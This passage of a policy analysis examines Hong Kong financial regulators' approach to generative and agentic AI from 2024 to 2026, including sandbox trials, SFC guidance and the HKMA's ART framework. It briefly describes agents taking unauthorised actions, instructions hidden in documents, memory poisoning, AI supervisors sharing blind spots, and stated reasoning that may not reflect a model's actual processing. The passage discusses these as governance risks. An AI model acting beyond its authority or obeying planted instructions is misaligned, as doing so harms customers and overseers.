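In a test, one client might ask for "a low-risk fund" and another, in the same circumstances, for "somewhere safe to put my savings". The chatbot should not recommend a money market fund to one and a fund of risky bonds to the other. The broker would need to find and fix such differences before launch and keep looking for them afterwards, even if an employee checks the answers.

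The FSTB praised chatbots for round-the-clock availability and personalised recommendations, but a broker that needs an employee to review every recommendation can offer both at night only if it pays someone to work then. The FSTB had left this conflict between the two tracks open. For investment advice, the SFC resolved it by giving priority to control.

The broker could avoid some of the cost by letting the chatbot explain the factsheets while a human adviser makes the recommendations. The chatbot would then probably fall outside the three uses that the SFC named. Explaining is hard to separate from recommending, though, because a client who asks which of two funds is safer may well treat the explanation as advice.

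### The HKMA's sandbox

The HKMA's main contribution was the GenA.I. Sandbox, which it had launched with Cyberport on 13 August 2024, more than two months before the policy statement. The FSTB was therefore partly taking credit for work already under way. Banks in the sandbox get feedback from their supervisor, technical help and free computing power. HKMA's *Transformation of Hong Kong's Banking Sector under "Fintech 2025"* (2025) points out that this lets them check a system's accuracy and security before they commit money to it.

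The HKMA announced the first cohort on 19 December 2024. The 15 use cases, chosen from more than 40 submissions, involved 10 banks and four technology partners. The banks included HSBC, Bank of China (Hong Kong) and the digital bank Livi. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (Chu, 2025), trials began in early 2025 and formally ended on 31 October, when the HKMA published its findings and a second cohort began.

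According to the HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), banks cut the time needed to prepare reports of suspicious transactions by 30–80%, and the time to process one type of memo from a day to about five minutes. Users rated 86% of outputs favourably, and over 70% of credit assessments as valuable references. These figures are encouraging, but the banks supplied them, and the HKMA's summary of results does not name the banks or give sample sizes. Up to 30% of the credit assessments may not have been valuable, which is a good reason to keep a loan officer involved.

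The most detailed experiment was on money laundering. One bank wanted Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write reports of suspicious transactions. The unmodified model's drafts were too poor to score. With better instructions and some examples, it scored below 0.02 on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a text's wording matches a reference text on a scale from 0 to 1. After the bank fine-tuned the model on 1,000 sample narratives, both scores rose above 0.86.

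The HKMA concluded that the model was a viable aid to investigators. The scores show that it had learned to write in the right form, but they are much weaker evidence that it had the facts right, because a report that named the wrong account could still match an expert's wording almost perfectly.

In another trial, a team fine-tuned a small model on past fraud investigations and found it about as accurate as a much larger general model, while using far less computing power, according to the HKMA's *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium* (2025). The earlier InvestLM was built on a similar idea. This is good news for smaller firms that cannot afford much computing. But the HKMA found that preparing the data often took at least as much time and money as fine-tuning, and a small firm may not have many past investigations to learn from.

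#### Hallucination, bias and explanations

The banks tried to reduce hallucination by telling models to answer only from supplied documents and to cite the passage they had used. One bank set its model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are, to between 0.1 and 0.3 so that it would usually choose the most likely wording. The HKMA described carefully written instructions as "a mitigation, not a guarantee", and the banks accepted that high-stakes uses needed several layers of protection.

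One bank tested its chatbot for bias by asking it pairs of questions that differed only in one detail, such as the customer's gender or age. It compared more than 500 results for differences in content, clarity and tone.

Some banks used another, less convincing remedy, rewriting customers' questions to remove words that might trigger stereotypes. In the HKMA's example, a question about whether a product suits "an elderly retiree" becomes one about a person with "a low-risk tolerance and fixed income". The change is meant to prevent assumptions based on age, but it assumes that retired people avoid risk, when plenty are willing to take it.

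A bank trained a model to set out its reasoning on small-business loan applications step by step, so that loan officers could check it. This makes errors in the figures or the lending criteria easier to find. However, the written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer, because a language model can write a plausible justification that does not match its internal processing. The HKMA acknowledged that fully understanding these models would need longer-term research. It also started Project Noor with the Bank for International Settlements and other regulators to develop tools for explaining AI, a subject the FSTB had singled out in paragraph 15.

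The sandbox changed no rules, and in 2025 HKMA officials were still referring banks to the August 2024 circular on generative AI, though they did not always describe it in the same way. In *Opening remarks* in April, the HKMA's deputy chief executive, Darryl Chan (2025), tied human involvement to "the early stage" of deployment, as the circular does. In October, Au said the HKMA required banks to offer an opt-out, without mentioning the early stage or the circular's qualification, "as far as practicable". A bank that wants to withdraw the opt-out once its system is established would be wise to ask the HKMA first.

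### Adoption in 2025

Two figures for AI use in 2025 are easy to confuse because both are 75%. The first is for AI of any kind in banking. In January 2025 the HKMA surveyed banks with significant operations in Hong Kong and received 56 submissions covering 58 institutions. According to the HKMA's *Fintech Adoption* (2025), 75% had adopted AI, up from 59% in 2022, although some of the technology surveyed was still at a basic or intermediate level. In the same survey, 59% named regulatory frameworks as a challenge in adopting financial technology.

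The second figure, 75%, is for generative AI across the financial industry. It comes from a survey of 55 banks, insurers and wealth and asset managers, conducted between October 2024 and January 2025 by the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research, the research arm of an academy set up with the HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA. According to the HKMA's *Report on "Financial Services in the Era of Generative AI"*, the 75% includes firms that were only piloting or designing a use, or exploring where to invest. Chan and Au both cited the figure without mentioning the last group, which made adoption sound more advanced than it was. The institute expected the share to reach 87% within three to five years.

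The second figure is not directly comparable with the 38% in Finastra's 2023 survey, because Finastra counted only firms that had started to roll out generative AI. Fintech News Hong Kong's *Adoption of GenAI Rises in Hong Kong's Financial Sector* (2025) compares the two to show a significant increase, but some of the apparent growth comes from the second figure's broader definition.

The institute's survey supports the FSTB's concern about smaller firms. Among large firms, 83% were using generative AI or taking steps towards it, compared with 63% of small ones. Most uses in 2024 were internal, and assistants for employees were the most common. Customer-facing uses were mainly chatbots and sales and marketing. The SFC's strictest requirements, which concern advice and research for clients, therefore probably affected few firms at first.

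## How AI agents tested the approach in 2026

Most of the AI that Hong Kong's financial firms used in 2024 gave answers and left people to act on them. Agentic AI plans and carries out multi-step tasks with some autonomy, so it may look up a customer's accounts, decide what to do and then do it. By the summer of 2026, some of the city's largest institutions were running agents in their operations, and regulators had to work out what "human-in-the-loop" means when software acts on its own.

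### Why agents strain the 2024 text

The policy statement recommends that people evaluate and correct a model's output to address hallucination. This suits a chatbot or an analysis tool, because a wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it. An agent, however, can pay the wrong account before anyone reads its output. In The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents?*, Lee Wan Sie, who directs work on AI governance at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that generative AI mostly raises questions about what a system produces, while agentic AI adds the question of what it is authorised to do.

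Errors also compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 36%. These estimates can be too pessimistic because agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes. But an early mistake can also spoil everything after it. If an agent misreads a customer's income, it may do the rest of a loan assessment perfectly and still reach the wrong decision, and a person who sees only the result may not notice anything wrong.

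An agent may also do things that nobody authorised, because it misunderstood its task or an attacker hid instructions in a document it read. In *Response to Consultation*, Stephen T lists the agent risks that the Financial Stability Board named in a consultation report on AI. These include unauthorised actions, disruption to connected systems and "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants false information in what an agent remembers between tasks. In its comments to the Board, IMDA suggested mapping how untrusted data can move through a system, letting agents connect only to approved servers, and logging what they do there. These controls limit what an agent can reach without requiring a person to approve each action.

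Bernard (2026), in *Agentic AI*, a guide for company directors, finds that Hong Kong's regulatory and governance documents consistently expect meaningful human oversight, usually in the form of a human-in-the-loop. If a person must approve every step, an agent loses most of its value, and an employee who approves hundreds of steps a day will probably stop reading them. The looser definition in the FSTB's footnote avoids this problem, but a firm might take it as permission to check on the agent only occasionally.

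### The sandbox turns to agents

The regulators could test this approach in the HKMA's GenA.I. Sandbox. The HKMA (2025) chose a second cohort in October 2025, and trials began in early 2026, according to the Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating AI innovation*. The theme was "A.I. vs. A.I.", which includes using one AI system to check the quality of another's output. Several banks also planned to attack their own systems with AI to test how well those systems withstood deepfake fraud.

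The tests were over by 15 October 2026, and the HKMA called the results positive. *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* (赵, 2026) reports that over 60% of the 27 use cases, or at least 17, had explored agents. The trials varied, even within one bank. HSBC tested one system that turned text into sign language for deaf customers and another that looked for deepfake photos and altered documents during identity checks. "Positive" is hard to interpret without error rates, particularly for agents, where the important figure is how often they did something they should not have done.

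In March 2026 the scheme expanded beyond banking. The MPFA's *Regulators launch GenA.I. Sandbox++ to foster A.I. innovation across financial services* announced that the SFC, the IA and the MPFA were joining the HKMA and Cyberport. Participants get free use of the processors at Cyberport's supercomputing centre, according to an MPFA circular (2026). The AFRC is not a partner, although the policy statement also covers accountants.

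| Cohort | Proposals | Use cases chosen | Institutions | Technology partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (December 2024) | Over 40 | 15 | 10 banks | 4 |
| Second (October 2025) | Over 60 | 27 | 20 banks | 14 |
| Sandbox++ (August 2026) | Nearly 100 | 36 | 30 financial institutions | 27 |

The first cohort of Sandbox++ focuses on AI agents. According to the HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*, firms will test whole processes, including opening accounts, making payments and handling insurance claims, and study how AI can supervise other AI's actions as they happen. Technical trials were due to start late in 2026, so it is too early for results.

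Supervision by AI is attractive because it can keep up with an agent, which a person cannot. But two systems built on the same or similar models may share blind spots, in which case the supervisor approves the mistakes that most need catching. Instead of checking the agent, a person has to check the supervisor by testing it on cases where the right answer is known.

### The Policy Address

The Chief Executive's annual Policy Address on 16 September 2026 dealt with AI across the whole government. It covered seven areas of AI risk governance, an AI commissioner, guidance on agents, and studies of liability and jobs. The studies matter for finance because the 2024 policy statement did not settle who bears the loss when an AI system makes a mistake and offered little to staff whose jobs are at risk.

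### The HKMA's framework, discussion paper and Project SAGE

On 15 October the HKMA published its "ART" (accountability, resilience and trust) framework for banks. Arthur Yuen, the HKMA's deputy chief executive, called the move from generative to agentic AI an important new stage for banking. He said the framework would give banks a clear basis for developing and using AI responsibly, with clear responsibilities, resilient operations and effective human oversight.

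The HKMA had already applied the "no black-box excuse" of 2019 to AI agents. Raymond Chan, its head of enforcement, told the Asian Financial Forum 2026 that AI was sometimes making decisions and no longer just assisting. He said that if the HKMA found a problem in a bank's controls, it would never accept the excuse that the machine had caused it, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

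Resilience is harder with an agent than with a chatbot. A bank can switch off a chatbot and send customers to a call centre, but an agent stopped halfway through a task may have sent a payment without recording it. The bank would need to know which steps the agent had finished and how to undo them. Trust presumably requires that customers know an agent is involved and have a way to challenge what it does.

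ART continues the Hong Kong Government's existing approach. Paragraph 11 of the policy statement already listed human oversight, accountability and operational resilience among the things the Government emphasises for responsible use of AI.

The HKMA's *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector* contains the more specific ideas. It proposes that banks tell customers about agents, offer human help and review, maintain meaningful human oversight, and keep agents' actions traceable. The discussion paper gives the HKMA's preliminary views and neither creates obligations nor reinterprets existing ones, according to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a response that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill submitted on 16 November.

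Thornhill tests human review with an imaginary customer, Mei Lau, who earns HK$24,000 a month in salary and HK$6,000 from a regular contract. She applies for a loan that requires an income of HK$30,000, and an AI agent refuses her without human approval. In one version, the agent has mistaken the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts. The refusal notice names the excluded payments, so Lau can explain them, and a reviewer corrects the mistake using ordinary bank records. In the other version, the agent has correctly applied a rule that excludes contracts with less than 90 days' notice. Lau asks why the rule exists, but the reviewer cannot tell her because nobody has given him the bank's reasons.

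The example is fictional, and Thornhill has not tried the proposal with banks or customers. But the example shows a weakness in "human review" as a safeguard, since a reviewer who has the records but not the reasons behind a policy can only confirm that the agent followed it. Review after the event also works best for decisions a bank can reverse, like this one, and is much less useful to a customer whose money has already gone to a fraudster.

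#### Project SAGE

The HKMA launched Project SAGE, which studies payments by AI agents, on 2 November, the first day of Hong Kong FinTech Week. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026) lists shopping, corporate cash management, and payments between machines as the uses the project will examine. Its expert group includes members from financial institutions and technology providers. Cheng's *Know your agent* (2026) describes the project's aim as dealing with the governance and security risks of agents that carry out transactions.

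Two of the main issues are an agent's identity and its authority. A bank that receives an order from a shopping agent needs to know whose agent it is and what the owner has allowed it to buy. If the owner set a limit of HK$500, the bank should be able to refuse a payment of HK$5,000 even though the agent is genuine.

This goes beyond the FSTB's policy statement, which dealt with AI that financial firms use. At the same conference, Financial Secretary Paul Chan said that agents can carry out tasks but regulatory responsibility stays with the financial institution, and that whoever deploys an AI must answer for what it does, according to Now財經台's *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任*. Chan's principle is clear enough when a bank runs the agent, but it does not settle who should pay for mistakes when a customer brings an agent made by a technology company, because the bank did not deploy it.

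### The SFC's survey of large institutions

The SFC published its first survey of AI use on the same day. It had questioned 20 large financial institutions, with 78 affiliated licensed corporations in Hong Kong, in July and August 2026. According to 智通财经's *香港证监会：人工智能应用日益普及 负责任的规模化发展仍具挑战* (2026), 30% were using agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it. They used agents mainly to find information, prepare content, write software and run operational workflows, and for some trading-related activities. The SFC also found that 90% had connected AI tools to their internal systems and 95% expected to speed up their use of AI over the next 12 months.

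These percentages are less precise than they look. If they refer to the 20 institutions, 30% is six and 25% is five, so two more firms would move either figure by ten points. It is also unclear what counts as an agent. One firm may count a tool that searches three databases in turn, while another counts only systems that can place an order. The SFC noted that the agents differed in autonomy and human involvement. Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise scepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption in *An agentic bank?* because there is no clear definition and no good way to measure the return.

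The 90% figure has a similar limitation. AI tools that can only read a client's file and tools that can change it both count as connected to an internal system, but they carry very different risks.

A sample of large institutions also can't show what small brokers and fund managers are doing. Small firms may use fewer agents because they have less money and fewer specialists, or they may buy ready-made agents and know less about how the agents work. The 78 affiliates belong to the same large groups, so they don't represent small firms either. The adoption figures don't show how often agents failed or whether clients lost money.

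Firms reported that they struggled to turn pilots into working systems, were unsure of the costs and benefits, and lacked good data and skilled staff. They also found it harder to maintain clear accountability and human supervision as the number of applications grew.

### What becomes of the human in the loop

Julia Leung, the SFC's chief executive, responded to this last problem at FinTech Week. She said that agents can accumulate errors over many steps, act without authority and unintentionally disrupt other institutions, but that having people review every intermediate step is impractical. 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升 将按情况就代理型AI的采用提供额外指引* (2026) reports that the SFC will use the survey and the Sandbox++ trials to write principles-based guidance for more autonomous uses. Srinivasan (2026), in *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*, adds that the guidance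 is meant to preserve human accountability and oversight throughout the workflow.

Until then, the SFC expects firms to give an agent clear objectives, define the data it may access and the actions it may take, and have effective ways to monitor it and intervene. These controls should match the agent's authority and potential impact. The SFC does not require a person to approve every output or action.

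A broker might, for example, use an agent to keep clients' portfolios close to an agreed mix of shares and bonds. The broker could let the agent read each client's holdings and prepare orders, but not change the mix or withdraw money. Small orders might go through automatically while an employee approves large ones, and the system could stop itself if it suddenly prepared ten times the usual number of orders. People would control the process without seeing most of the decisions.

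Leung suggested that firms start by giving agents more freedom in low-impact, reversible work, such as back-office processes and monitoring. Investment advice, portfolio decisions and trading need stricter safeguards. This is sensible, though monitoring is a doubtful example. If an agent wrongly dismisses a warning about a suspicious trade, the firm can reopen the case only if somebody notices the mistake.

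Whether the SFC has departed from the 2024 approach depends on the text used for comparison. The FSTB wrote that AI "should not replace human judgment and analysis", and an agent that places orders without human review replaces some of that judgment. The SFC's 2024 circular also expects human review of high-risk output by default. On this reading, the regulators have quietly given up part of the original promise because the technology made it inconvenient.

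On the other reading, the SFC is doing what the FSTB asked. Matching controls to an agent's authority and impact applies the policy statement's risk-based approach, and the footnote on the human-in-the-loop does not require a person to approve each decision. The FSTB also listed freeing staff for "supervision, system development and quality assurance" among the benefits of automation. A person who sets an agent's limits and investigates its failures is doing that kind of work.

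The second reading fits the policy statement better overall, but it does not fully reconcile the SFC's new position with its circular. A firm can skip reviewing intermediate steps and still check the final recommendation before a client sees it, but it cannot skip reviewing some final outputs in high-risk uses and still comply with the circular. The SFC has not said it is dropping the older requirement, and Leung wants stricter safeguards for advice, so a broker would be unwise to treat her speech as permission to let an agent advise clients unchecked. The SFC will need to settle this in its new guidance.

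The FSTB does not appear to have taken part. None of these announcements mentions a revised policy statement, so the 2024 wording presumably still applies, including the sentence on human judgement.

### Smaller banks and the comparison with Singapore

Setting limits on an agent and monitoring it takes less labour than approving each action, but it requires more expertise. Someone has to decide what the agent may do, test it under realistic conditions and recognise when it starts to misbehave. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reports that the industry welcomed the HKMA's latest paper but that smaller banks could face challenges with model governance. A large bank can have separate teams build and validate an agent, while a small one may have the same few people do both, or may rely on the supplier's tests.

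In 2024, the FSTB worried that smaller firms would lack access to AI. Sandbox++ helps by offering free computing power, but only to selected firms, and they still need experienced staff. The regulators could help more by publishing the tests and limits that worked in the trials in enough detail for other firms to copy them.

Singapore has instead put AI risk management for financial institutions under a single set of guidelines. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks, insurers and securities firms, issued them on 7 October 2026, according to Wizpresso's *The State of AI Adoption and Governance Amongst Hong Kong-listed Companies*. Eight days later, the HKMA published a framework for banks alone.

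Singapore's approach covers every sector at once, while Hong Kong's guidance has developed sector by sector. A single set of guidelines is simpler for a group that owns a bank, a broker and an insurer. In Hong Kong, an agent that moves a customer's savings into an investment fund could fall under both the HKMA's expectations and the SFC's, and the two regulators may not describe human oversight in the same way.

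Hong Kong's approach has the advantage of detailed guidance in sectors where the regulator has written it. The SFC can tell brokers to test whether a model gives the same investment advice when a client rewords a question, a test of little use to an insurer assessing storm damage. A single document for all sectors has to be more general or contain separate rules for each one.

Each city also has commercial reasons to avoid being much stricter than the other. Cheng (2026), in *Hong Kong and Singapore step up AI push in financial services*, describes them as developing their regulatory frameworks while attracting investment from banks and technology companies. Hong Kong could get some of the benefit of Singapore's model without merging its regulators if the four that run Sandbox++ agreed on a definition of an agent and a minimum standard for human oversight.
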